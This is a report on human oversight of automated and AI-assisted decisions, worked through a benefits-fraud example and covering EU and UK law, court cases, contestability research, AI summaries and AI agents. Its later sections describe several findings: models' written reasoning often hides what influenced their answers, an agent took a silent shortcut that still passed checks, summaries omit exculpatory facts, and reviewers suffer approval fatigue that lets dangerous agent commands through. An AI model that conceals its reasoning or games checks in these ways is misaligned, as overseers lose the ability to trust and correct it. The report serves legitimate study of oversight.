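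Once the officer has made a decision, a log can improve it only if she uses the log to correct it. Logs mainly help the office learn from its mistakes and let others check what happened. The experiments on explanations, confidence and forcing tested what people see before they decide, so they give no evidence about logs. The software can record most of a log automatically, but writing reasons at one minute per claim would take about 17 hours for 1,000 claims.

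### Changing the job as well as the screen

Even a well-designed screen won't help much if managers discourage officers from disagreeing with the system. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of support. According to the EDPS, advisers could override it, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

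The EDPS's 2025 paper lists twelve mistaken assumptions that lead organisations to expect too much of oversight. Two are about the technology: that a system will meet only the conditions its designers planned for, and that it will hand over to a person in any other conditions. Seven are about how people and systems interact. Organisations assume that automation doesn't affect human judgement, that a decision isn't automated if a person supervises it, that the person has real authority, and that the person has suitable means to override the system. They also assume that people and machines do better together, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for a defective system. The last three are about the operators: that they know what to do, are able to do it and have the right intentions.

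The paper recommends that employers provide training, decent working conditions and enough time for review, treat oversight as an important safeguard, and avoid scapegoating the operator for the system's failures. On the technical side, it recommends explainable decisions and a clear interface, although it also lists explainability among the mistaken assumptions. The EDPS acknowledges that explanations can increase over-reliance, and notes that when the stakes are high, many scholars prefer models simple enough for people to follow directly.

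The EDPS gives more specific advice on training. It recommends showing operators examples of the system's failures and cites research in which this reduced automation bias. Benefits officers could study a sample of cases in which the system flagged honest claimants after they moved. The EDPS also describes software that inserts fictional threats into airport X-ray images and immediately shows screeners whether they caught them, but benefits officers rarely get such feedback.

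*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes co-design workshops in which people with grading experience were asked what would help them. Twelve students and researchers in psychology and computer science, in four groups of three, had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began regrading every answer themselves, then found this inefficient and frustrating. One said the layout of the answers had brought back old grading habits.

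The participants wanted to understand their role and the AI's strengths and weaknesses, to contribute something meaningful, and to exchange ideas with colleagues and the AI. In their paper prototypes, they grouped unusual and borderline answers so that an overseer could focus, for example, on students who had narrowly failed. Two groups left out the option to accept or reject individual answers because it drew people back into grading. Some gave the AI a human name or portrayed it as a dancing penguin, which the researchers warn could increase bias or over-reliance.

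The researchers combined these ideas with a theory of what makes work satisfying and derived twelve points for designers to consider. They didn't test whether the prototypes helped anyone catch more errors, and the participants had never used AI for grading. Removing the "accept" button in the benefits office might free officers to look for patterns, but it would also be risky, because any claims that nobody examined would again be solely automated decisions.

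For each remedy, the table shows which ability it supports, the evidence for it and how long it would take for 1,000 flagged claims. The times are illustrative.

| Remedy | Ability served | Strength of evidence | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based explanation | Reconstruct, in part | Strong evidence that it often fails to improve decisions; can increase acceptance of wrong outputs | Seconds per claim |
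| Links from factors to source documents | Compare and assess | Moderate, from other tasks with explanations that people could check | About 8 hours for one factor per claim |
| Access to the whole file | Compare and assess | Moderate; hotline staff used original records well, but access alone is not enough | About 83 hours at five minutes per claim |
| Confidence display | Assess | Mixed | Little; may save time by directing attention |
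| Judging first | Compare | Moderate for resisting wrong outputs; no overall gain in accuracy in the study by Buçinca and colleagues | About 17 hours if recording a judgement takes a minute, plus time for unflagged claims |
| Forced 30-second wait | Compare, indirectly | Limited; similar results to judging first in one experiment | About 8 hours |
| Independent second review | Compare | Weak; the EDPS recommends it but gives no results | About 83 hours, plus time to settle disagreements |
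| Log of what the system and reviewer saw | Reconstruct, after the decision | No direct test of its effect on decisions | Almost none if automatic; about 17 hours with written reasons |
| Training on known failures | Assess | Some support in research cited by the EDPS | A few hours per officer |
| Interface that groups unusual and borderline cases | Assess | Weak; twelve people's suggestions, with no test of the prototypes | May save time |

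## What does it take to contest a decision?

An officer who has the file and time to read it may conclude that a flag is wrong but be unable to change what happens to the claimant. She then has to contest the decision before someone who can change it. The claimant may have to do the same from outside the office, usually with far less information. Crick stresses that other people's agency matters as well as the operator's. He considers notice, reasons, challenge and redress part of the same system of control as monitoring and override buttons.

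### When the officer disagrees

An override button lets the officer change one output. It doesn't help if only a supervisor can clear the claim, or if the mistake is in the system. Suppose she notices that the people she clears have often just moved house. She can clear them one at a time, but the system will keep adding points for a change of address.

She therefore needs a way to escalate to a named colleague who must answer by a set date and has the power to correct the claim or suspend the system. Escalation can also reveal patterns that no single officer sees. If each of ten officers recognises only three of the wrongly flagged people who have moved and reports them to the same analyst, the analyst has 30 similar mistakes to investigate.

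Whether claimants are paid in the meantime also matters. The office could keep paying them until the supervisor decides. If an officer disputes 68 flags and is right about 50 of them, the office would pay 50 honest claimants on time and 18 fraudulent ones for a few extra days.

The EU's AI Act requires deployers to give overseers authority and support, but it doesn't expressly forbid employers from punishing overseers who use that authority. Corrêa and colleagues count the lack of provisions on organisational oversight among the Act's weaknesses.

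### A law that protects overseers

One EU law that addresses reprisals is the Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which covers companies that organise work through apps, such as food delivery and ride-hailing. Article 10 requires these companies to employ enough people to oversee automated decisions, and to give them the competence, training and authority to override those decisions. Overseers must also be protected from dismissal, disciplinary measures and "other adverse treatment" when they exercise their functions.

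This protects an overseer who reinstates a driver against her manager's wishes. It is less clear whether she is protected if the company disciplines her for working too slowly. She may have missed her target because she was checking the evidence, but her employer can call it a productivity problem. If a driver or courier shows facts suggesting that a platform dismissed them for exercising their rights, the directive requires the platform to prove that it had another reason. The directive doesn't extend this rule to overseers, so they depend on national employment law.

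The directive also requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. It doesn't specify how much that person must know about the case. Other provisions require the company to give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, which puts some pressure on it to learn the facts.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Stawiska (2026) reported in EUobserver that all but four missed the deadline, in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and adds that about ten other states had finished consultations or published work plans. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) of Human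 Rights Watch, in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, had counted only three, without Lithuania. They found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

The delay matters because a directive binds governments. Workers and overseers at a private company generally can't enforce one against the company until their country has passed its own law. Even then, the directive wouldn't help the benefits officer, since her office is not a labour platform.

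### What the affected person can demand

When an organisation justifies a solely automated decision by a contract or by the person's consent, Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives that person the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22(3) doesn't apply directly if the organisation relies on a law that permits the automation, as a benefits office normally would. That law must contain its own suitable safeguards, so a claimant has to look there for how to object.

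Britain's Article 22C applies to significant decisions that are solely automated, whatever their justification. The ICO's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), lists its safeguards as information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the result. A British claimant therefore has these rights against a benefits office that automates its decisions under public law. The claimant does not have them if an officer was meaningfully involved, but can still appeal to a social security tribunal in the usual way.

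Article 86 of the AI Act helps to fill this gap because it also covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of an AI system's output. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, anyone significantly affected by such a decision has the right to ask the deployer for clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. A legal commentary published by AlgoSoc therefore questions how much the article adds to the GDPR, but concludes that it can still be useful.

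Article 86 gives the claimant a right to an explanation, but not to have anyone review the case. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the explanation must at least enable people to challenge the decision effectively. It's also uncertain when the right begins. The amendment summarised in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* moved the rules for systems such as the benefits office's to December 2027. Lawyers could argue that this delay doesn't affect Article 86, because it is in a separate part of the Act, on remedies, or that it does, because the article covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk.

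The Platform Work Directive offers the most complete procedure. Besides written reasons, workers get a contact person with whom they can discuss the facts behind a decision, and who must have the competence and authority for that role. If workers ask for a review, the platform must send a precise and substantiated reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed their rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making it, or pay compensation if it can't. These deadlines fit together badly because the first runs from the request and the second from the decision. A driver who asks for a review ten days after a suspension may wait until day 24 for the reply, ten days after the platform should have corrected any infringement.

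| Right | Decisions covered | What the person can learn | Who must look again |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Articles 15 and 22(3) | Solely automated; the right to contest applies directly only where the basis is contract or consent | The procedure and principles applied to their data | A human at the organisation |
| UK Article 22C | Solely automated and significant | Information about the decision | A human at the organisation |
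| AI Act Article 86 | Based on the output of most listed high-risk systems, even if a person decides | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Nobody |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Taken or supported by automated systems on labour platforms | An explanation, with written reasons for the most serious decisions | The platform, which must reply within two weeks |

### A phone contract for ten euros

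A dispute over a small phone contract settled much of what the GDPR requires an organisation to explain. An Austrian phone company refused a customer, whom the court calls CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her unlikely to pay. When CK asked how the assessment had reached that result, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight. But the information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit was very good.

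An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate. The company added nothing, the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling accepted that, and CK went back to court. An expert appointed by that court thought she should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check that this information was true.

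In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) that CK had a right to an explanation, but not to everything on the expert's list. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form she can understand. The court reasoned that people can't use their right to contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. It therefore held that handing over a complex formula or describing every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

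They suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far the result would have changed with different data, which is called a *counterfactual explanation*. In the benefits example, the office could tell the man whose rental deposit was returned that, without this payment, his score would have been 55, below the threshold for a flag. He would then know that a letter from his former landlord could get the flag removed. A fuller explanation would add that his score would also have been below the threshold if neither the change of address nor the mismatch in his hours had counted.

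Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The court held that a company that claims this must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was involved. A regulator or court can therefore check a secret method even if the person it affects never sees all of it. CK had waited more than five years since the 2019 ruling, and the case still had to return to Vienna.

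### Scores that nobody could check

Houston's school district used a secret scoring method when it decided which teachers to dismiss. Software from a private company, SAS, compared pupils' test results with predictions and turned the difference into a score for each teacher. The teachers' union sued, and in *Houston Federation of Teachers v Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court rejected several of the union's arguments but let its procedural due process claim proceed. The US Constitution requires a public body to follow a fair procedure before it takes away a protected interest in a job.

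The teachers had no way to find out whether their scores were correct. SAS kept its equations and source code secret, and the district didn't check the calculations itself. Even the teachers' expert, who had far more access than an ordinary teacher would, couldn't reproduce the scores. The district also warned that correcting the data for one teacher would mean paying to rerun the whole analysis, which might change other teachers' scores. So even a teacher who found a mistake might have struggled to get it corrected.

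The judge didn't order SAS to publish its code. He wrote that if a public body bases such decisions on secret methods that are incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the secrets alone. The parties settled later in 2017, and the district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores remained unverifiable. The case shows how a right to a hearing can be worthless when nobody there can examine the main evidence. But the ruling only allowed the claim to go to trial, so it doesn't establish how much a teacher must be able to check.

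### Must the claimant know how the system works?

Scholars of *contestability* ask how to build systems that people can challenge effectively. In *Human Intervention in Automated Decision-Making* (2019), Almada argues that this has to begin with design, because someone who steps in after the decision can do little unless the system was built to allow correction. In *Contestable AI by Design* (2022), Alfrink, Keller and colleagues reviewed the literature and collected the features that such a system needs, including explanations, ways to request human review, and tools that let affected people or outside groups scrutinise the system.

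*The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) pays more attention to procedure. It notes that the GDPR specifies little about what contesting a decision involves, and it compares possible designs. A law can set precise steps and deadlines or only a general standard. It can guarantee only a process or also state the grounds on which a person should win. The Platform Work Directive sets a precise step by requiring a reply within two weeks, while Article 22(3) of the GDPR comes close to setting only a general standard.

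The main disagreement is over what people must know to contest a decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that people can understand and contest a decision without learning the system's internal logic, if they know what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. Such an explanation is easier for the organisation to provide and for the reader to understand, and it protects trade secrets. Few claimants could use a formula anyway. The Austrian expert took nearly the opposite view, arguing that CK couldn't know whether the explanation was true without the formula and comparable scores. CK's case supports that worry, since the explanation she received didn't match the result.

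What a person needs in order to contest a decision depends largely on whether anyone can settle the matter without the score. Bank records and payslips can help establish whether the claimant committed fraud, so to win he mainly needs to know what the office suspects and why. A Houston teacher's score was an estimate with no independent fact to check it against, so she couldn't show that it was wrong without access to the calculation. A credit score falls between these cases, because CK could prove her income but not that she would pay her bills for the next two years.

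Even in a fraud case, facts and reasons aren't enough for every challenge. The man may accept that he moved house but object that this shouldn't count against him. To support this, he would need the system's error rate for people who have moved, which an explanation of his own score wouldn't include. To get it, he would need a court, a regulator or a claimants' group with access to many people's results. This is one reason to give outsiders tools for scrutiny, as Alfrink and colleagues recommend.

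### One claim, from the notice to the second review

Suppose the office stops the man's benefit and sends him a letter citing "irregularities" in his claim, with a month to ask for a review. The letter doesn't tell him that an AI system flagged him or that the deposit matters, so he may send proof of identity and a description of his hardship. His challenge fails because neither addresses the suspicion. In Michigan, where many claimants missed the questionnaires, they often couldn't begin a challenge.

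A better letter would list the deposit, the change of address and the mismatch in his hours. He could then send a statement from the landlord and his payslips. He might still lose if the data are wrong and he can't see them. For example, the payroll database may hold the hours from an old contract. Unless the office shows him the figure it used, he'll defend the hours on his claim form without realising that the error is in the payroll database. In C-203/22, the court treated the right to check one's own data as separate from the right to an explanation, so he should ask for both.

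His documents go to a second reviewer. If she has the whole file, she can decide the claim again and restore his income. But suppose his employer has closed and he has no payslips. The landlord's letter explains the deposit, but he can't explain the mismatch in hours. If the reviewer can reconstruct why the system flagged him, she can see that it would not have done so without the deposit. That doesn't prove his innocence, but it means the remaining suspicion is weak by the office's own measure. If she sees only "95, high risk", she may assume that the score still counts against him and uphold the decision.

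She also has to reply to him. If he asks why the office stopped his income, she needs a record of what the system and the first officer relied on. Without it, she can still replace the decision if she has enough other evidence, but she can't defend it or say what went wrong. The mistake may then recur. The landlord's letter is in the file, but the system doesn't read the file, so the next run could give him 95 points again unless somebody marks the deposit as explained in the data the system does read.

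When the score is the main evidence, as in Houston, the reviewer can't decide the case afresh instead. She would have to either confirm a number she can't check or discard it, and neither would answer the teacher's objection.

### Could appeals replace the first review?

An office might propose to drop its officers' review and let people appeal instead. This has some logic, since claimants know more about their own lives than an officer does, and reviewing only disputed cases would save much of the 83 hours it takes to read every file. The 30 honest claimants whose files contain no innocent explanation may also be able to clear themselves by sending a document the office never had.

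Few people appeal. KFF, an American health policy research group, found that patients appealed fewer than 1% of the claims that insurers on the federal marketplace refused in 2023 (*Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023*, 2025). In Medicare Advantage, private insurance for older and disabled Americans, patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of refused requests for treatment that year, and insurers reversed 81.7% of the appealed refusals at least in part (KFF, *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023*, 2025).

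At those Medicare Advantage rates, about 12 of the 100 honest claimants would appeal and about 10 would win. The other 90 would stay wrongly accused, compared with 50 if the careful officer who reads the files reviewed the cases. About 61 of the 100 would have to appeal for appeals alone to clear as many people as that officer would.

These figures are for health insurance. Someone who has lost their whole income has a stronger reason to appeal than someone disputing a medical bill, but may be less able to if they have no adviser or fear a fraud charge. The high success rate means that a low number of appeals is poor evidence that an organisation's decisions are right. It doesn't mean that four in five of the refusals nobody appealed were wrong, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

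When mistakes are corrected late, workers can also lose access to their work in the meantime. In a survey of platform workers in Texas, described by Simet and Bacciarelli, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing. The figures don't show how many appealed, or how many of those who weren't cleared had done nothing wrong.

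American constitutional law gives weight to this harm. In *Goldberg v Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing *before* the state cut off welfare payments, because eligible recipients may have nothing to live on while they wait. In *Mathews v Eldridge* (1976), it accepted a hearing after payments stopped for disability benefits, partly because those weren't based on financial need. On that reasoning, appeals could more easily replace prior review for a small adjustment than for the loss of someone's whole income.

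The benefits office could also ask claimants for an explanation before it stops their payments. An officer would read the file, send the man a specific question about the deposit and his hours, and decide once he had replied. This would supply the evidence missing from the file without making him appeal. The office would have to keep paying some fraudulent claimants while it waited, and it would need to contact claimants again if they didn't reply, which Michigan's system did not do.

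Appeals would still help find faults in the system. If 10 honest claimants won their appeals, about six would probably be people who had recently moved, although such people make up only 15% of those flagged. An analyst could notice this by sorting the successful appeals by type of claimant. At an appeal rate of 1%, there would be at most one successful appeal, which is too few to show a pattern.

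## What changes when AI writes the case file or acts by itself?

A second reviewer can help the man with the returned deposit because his file contains evidence that the fraud system never handled. In most of the classic studies, people could also check the system's output against evidence from elsewhere. Language models can now summarise the file, rank the evidence and draft the reasons for a decision, so the officer judges one AI system's output using information that another system selected. Systems called *agents* carry out whole tasks and may take dozens of actions to produce the one result she sees.

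### A summary with nothing wrong in it

Suppose the benefits office gives its officers an AI assistant that summarizes each file in half a page. The man's summary mentions a large deposit that doesn't match his declared income, a change of address in the same month, and a difference between the hours on his claim form and those in his contract. All of this is true, but the summary leaves out that the bank record names his former landlord and that his tenancy ended the same week. The officer reads the summary twice, finds no contradiction and confirms the flag, because nothing in it reveals what was left out.

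An omission from the summary is harder for her to catch than a false claim that the deposit was wages, because it gives her nothing to check.

Reading 1,000 summaries at one minute each takes about 17 hours, compared with 83 hours for the full files, so officers have a strong reason to stop opening the files. Suppose the summaries leave out the innocent explanation for 14 of the 70 honest claimants whose files contain one. An officer who would have cleared 50 of the 70 from the full files can find an explanation for only 56, and at the same rate she clears 40. Ten more honest people lose their income, even though she reasoned just as well about what she read.

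### How often summaries leave things out

The British government has tried such a tool on asylum claims, where an interview transcript can run to 50 pages or more. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), staff with AI summaries got through transcripts 23 minutes faster on average. A spot check found decisions of similar quality with and without the tool, and none of the staff interviewed thought it had influenced their decisions. But specialists had read every summary beforehand and removed the 9% they found inaccurate or incomplete, so the pilot can't show whether decision-makers would have noticed the faults. The summaries also gave no references to the transcript, which made them slow to check.

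In an April 2026 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), the minister Alex Norris described the tool as an aid that cannot decide a claim. A legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration law website, stresses that this tool and a second one for country information "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider". Both descriptions can be correct, and a caseworker who makes every decision herself may still never learn what the summary left out.

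Researchers have more data on medicine, where software called an AI scribe drafts the doctor's notes from a recorded consultation. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31.3% of 565 notes from three commercial scribes had at least one verified failure. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. In three earlier audits by people, omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors.

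Companies often use a second AI model to check such notes. Fox and colleagues, whose lead author works for an AI evaluation company, tested these checkers on pairs of notes that differed by a single error. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing, the checkers scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling the flawed note from the good one when something had been added or altered, but 0.50 to 0.63 when something had been left out. Rewording the question barely helped. The checkers did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the best version still caught only 37% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 6% of good notes.

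In a separate experiment that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, so people may not share this weakness. An officer could still use the method. Before she reads the summary, she could list what she needs to know, such as who sent the deposit, and then check the file for anything on her list that the summary leaves out.

*OmitEHR* (2026) describes software that checks AI-written summaries of hospital records for omissions. It learned from summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were common, and it flags sentences in the record that clinicians would probably have included but the AI left out. Checking a summary takes under 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents, so checking 1,000 would cost at most $130. The weakness for a benefits office is that software trained this way learns officers' old habits. If officers used to write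 down signs of fraud and ignore innocent explanations, the software wouldn't flag a summary that left out the landlord.

### Does the stated reasoning explain the answer?

A language model can also draft the reasons for a decision, and many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can help a reviewer reconstruct how the model reached its output only if it reflects what produced that output. Researchers call this property *faithfulness*.

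Researchers often test whether a model's written working reveals what influenced its answer by adding a hint to the question. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 openly available models 498 multiple-choice questions with hints pointing to an answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint in its working between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. An earlier test had found 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Different ways of counting gave results up to 13 percentage points apart on the same cases.

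Young also found, by a rough keyword count, that the models acknowledged the hint about 87.5% of the time in their working but only 28.6% of the time in the answer. This gap matters more for an officer, who has two minutes per claim and will read the answer, not the working. Suppose the assistant has seen the fraud score of 95 and recommends stopping the man's benefit. It may give his mismatched hours as the reason, even though it would have recommended paying him if the score had been 20.

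Even a full record of a model's working doesn't show which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted models many times from each point in their working on maths problems, to measure how much each step changed the chance of reaching the same final answer. In one case, two steps in which the model wondered whether it had made a mistake looked equally important, but one made no difference and the other raised that chance from 52% to 94%. AI judges that read the text were better than a simple baseline at finding the important steps, but fell far short of the best possible performance.

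The models in this study were small, and newer ones may do better. A short review in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) concludes that models trained to reason at length are more faithful than others but "far from perfect". Du and colleagues also cite evidence that the working tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right.

A drafted reason can still be useful. The officer can check whether the evidence supports it, as she would with a colleague's argument, without knowing how the model reached its answer. But she can't rely on it to learn why the system made its recommendation, or to explain that to the claimant. If the letter cites his hours as the reason and he sends payslips that settle the matter, he may get the same result next month because of the score. To find out whether the score affected the recommendation, the office would need to rerun the model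 without it and see whether the answer changes.

### Who decided what the question was?

Cristofaro, Bañón-Gomis and Giardino (2026), in *The invisible hand of generative AI*, want organisations to keep AI-supported decisions traceable, reconstructable and contestable. Roughly, a manager should be able to trace each claim to its source, work out how the AI selected and reworded the evidence, and still see the doubts and alternatives needed to challenge the result. In early 2025 they put ten open-ended questions to 120 managers at small and medium-sized Italian firms that used generative AI in their decisions.

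Some managers worried most about the start of the process, when the AI describes the problem and other ways of seeing it drop out of the discussion. One said that AI "quietly changes who 'owns' the frame". Another said that the cleaner summaries become, "the easier it is to forget what got compressed out". As a safeguard, one firm kept a "why-not" log of the framings and options it had rejected. Another stored its prompts and each version of the output with the decision, and a third required a person to write the "because" section that justifies the choice.

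A benefits office could adopt all of these, but the "because" section would protect the claimant only if the officer writing it had read the file. An officer who had seen only the summary could sincerely write, in her own words, that nothing explains the deposit. The study also doesn't show that any of the safeguards improved decisions. It relies on one manager's account from each firm, and 93 of the 120 managers described themselves as advanced users.

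*The Decision No One Authored* (Walton, 2026), a preprint by the founder of an AI company, extends the worry about framing. Suppose a recruiter uses a system that ranks applicants by how likely they are to become "high performers", a label based on the firm's past records. She can override any ranking, and the firm can name her as the person who approved each choice, but neither she nor anyone else has judged whether that label is the right standard for this job. Walton calls this an *answerability gap*. Many people are connected closely enough to the decision to be blamed, but none of them exercised the judgement that would make blaming them fair.

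Defenders of the tracking and tracing account could reply that it already covers this case, since a system that follows a distorted idea of merit doesn't respond to the relevant moral reasons. Walton answers that both conditions test the system against a standard but don't establish whether anyone took responsibility for setting it. He imagines software that sorts customer complaints by how likely they are to escalate, using a definition nobody disputes. Both conditions are met, but the operator has never decided how reliable a prediction must be before she acts on it.

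If the standard is a good one, it's hard to see who is worse off in that example. Officials also shouldn't each set their own standards, because a benefits officer who invented her own definition of fraud would be breaking the law. Walton allows for this, since somebody more senior can make the judgement. His argument is most useful as a reason for the office to ask whether anyone did. Suppose the assistant's hidden instruction is to "summarise the indicators of fraud in this file". That could explain why the landlord is missing, and an instruction to list the evidence on both sides might have included him. The officer's name on the decision doesn't show whether anyone considered the difference between the two instructions.

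### Three ways to oversee an agent

An AI agent plans how to reach a goal and carries out the plan using tools such as databases, a browser or email. The benefits office might tell one to "look into this claim" and let it search the bank records, write to the employer, draft a decision and suspend the payment. If each claim took 30 steps, 1,000 claims would take 30,000 steps. An officer who spent only ten seconds checking each step would need as long as it takes to read every file.

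*The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, describes how scientists in a computational biology laboratory deal with this when testing whether coding agents can do ordinary lab tasks. It distinguishes three kinds of oversight: after, during and before the agent's work.

Scientists discovered an AI agent's mistake only when they reviewed its steps afterwards, because its result looked correct. The agent was supposed to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the numbers passed the test. A benefits agent might similarly read one payslip and assume that the other months were the same. It would be right about some claimants and wrong about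 others, and a correct result wouldn't reveal the shortcut.

Such audits take a lot of reading. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to work out which two American presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. Asking the agent to explain itself is quicker, but the explanation may not be faithful to what the agent actually did. An audit also comes too late for a claimant whose payment has already stopped.

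Monitoring an agent while it works could prevent that, but the overseer has to follow the same mass of detail at the agent's speed. Passi and Singh recommend showing her a few signs that would reveal a serious problem in time. In one task, the lead researcher plotted the positions of a fly's left and right legs. A walking fly's legs alternate, so if the plotted lines didn't alternate, something had gone wrong. The plot could still miss an indexing error. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that confused them would attach every label to the wrong video frame while the graph still looked plausible. The team mostly examined runs after they had finished, so this case shows more about what a useful warning sign looks like than about how well people monitor agents live.

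Steering means setting the agent's instructions and limits before it starts. The scientists disagreed about how much to tell it. With brief instructions, the agent had to choose its own method and could misread the task. Detailed instructions might give away the solution, and then its success would be weak evidence of its ability. In a small trial, the agent did slightly worse with brief instructions and cost more to run with detailed ones. An officer has a related problem. In the time it takes her to spell out every check for a claim, she could have done much of the work herself.

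These observations come from one laboratory working on test tasks, so they show how oversight fails but not how often. Passi and Singh conclude that a pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to pause it.

### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask for permission before they act. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe the resulting *approval fatigue*, in which people approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because someone who only approves an agent's work gets less practice at the work itself and loses track of what is going on. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train systems on them, so that tired reviewers end up rewarding confident summaries that are easy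 to skim.

That loop is a hypothesis, and the paper reports no new experiment. However, Anthropic says in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless.

An experiment described on the same page is stronger evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, which Anthropic was introducing to replace most of the requests, blocked 89% of the same commands.

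Anthropic was defending a product decision, and the testers had little to lose in a test environment. The company also doesn't report how often the automated check blocked harmless commands in the experiment while catching 89% of the dangerous ones. Still, the testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed. Adding their approval to the check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

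Asking for approval more often could therefore reduce safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget and argues that a system that requests approval for everything can be less safe than one that asks only about the riskiest actions. In the extreme case, agents produce more than people can examine. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and warns that it can begin long before anything visibly fails.

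### What is left of reviewing each decision

Data protection law deals with decisions about people. It doesn't require an officer to approve every database search, so she could review only the agent's proposal to stop the man's income, not each of its 30 steps. That leaves 1,000 reviews instead of 30,000. But the agent will already have chosen which records to read and which facts to report, so her review is worth little unless she can open the sources herself.

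Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that the oversight duties in the EU's AI Act don't suit systems meant to work largely without people. Article 14, for example, gives overseers the power to reverse an output, but nobody can take back a letter that has already told an employer about a fraud investigation.

Major agent platforms now ask for approval before consequential actions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), their agents can pause, present information to a person and continue only after an explicit, recorded decision. Amazon's version also lets the person change the action or add information. The benefits officer would still have to verify the facts behind the action, because an early mistake, such as reading the wrong person's bank account, carries through to the final request. Somebody must also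 check that the list of consequential actions is complete, since a step that seems trivial, such as adding a note to a shared database, can have consequences if another agency acts on it.

People may judge a whole proposal better than a stream of small requests. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans its agent presents, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Many of the rejected plans were probably not what the user wanted, so the figure doesn't show that people spot dangerous ones.

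The office could also limit the agent's permissions in advance, letting it read bank records and draft decisions but not suspend payments or contact employers. The officer then doesn't need to watch for actions that the agent can't take, but she or a technician must be able to verify that the limits work and still fit the job. The limits need upkeep because every new capability requires new settings, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out. People also loosen limits that get in their way. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Limiting what an agent may do also doesn't make its work accurate, since an agent that can only draft decisions can still leave out the landlord.

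With sampling, officers would investigate a few finished claims thoroughly and leave the rest unreviewed. If the agent took a harmful shortcut in 5% of the 1,000 claims, a random sample of 50 would have a more than 90% chance of including at least one of them. If it did so in 1%, the chance would be only about 40%. Officers must be able to verify every step from the original records to the result, because an officer who checked only results would have passed the agent that measured one fly. Sampling can reveal a faulty method, but it helps a wrongly accused claimant outside the sample only if the office goes back to similar cases. Decisions that nobody reviewed would also count as solely automated.

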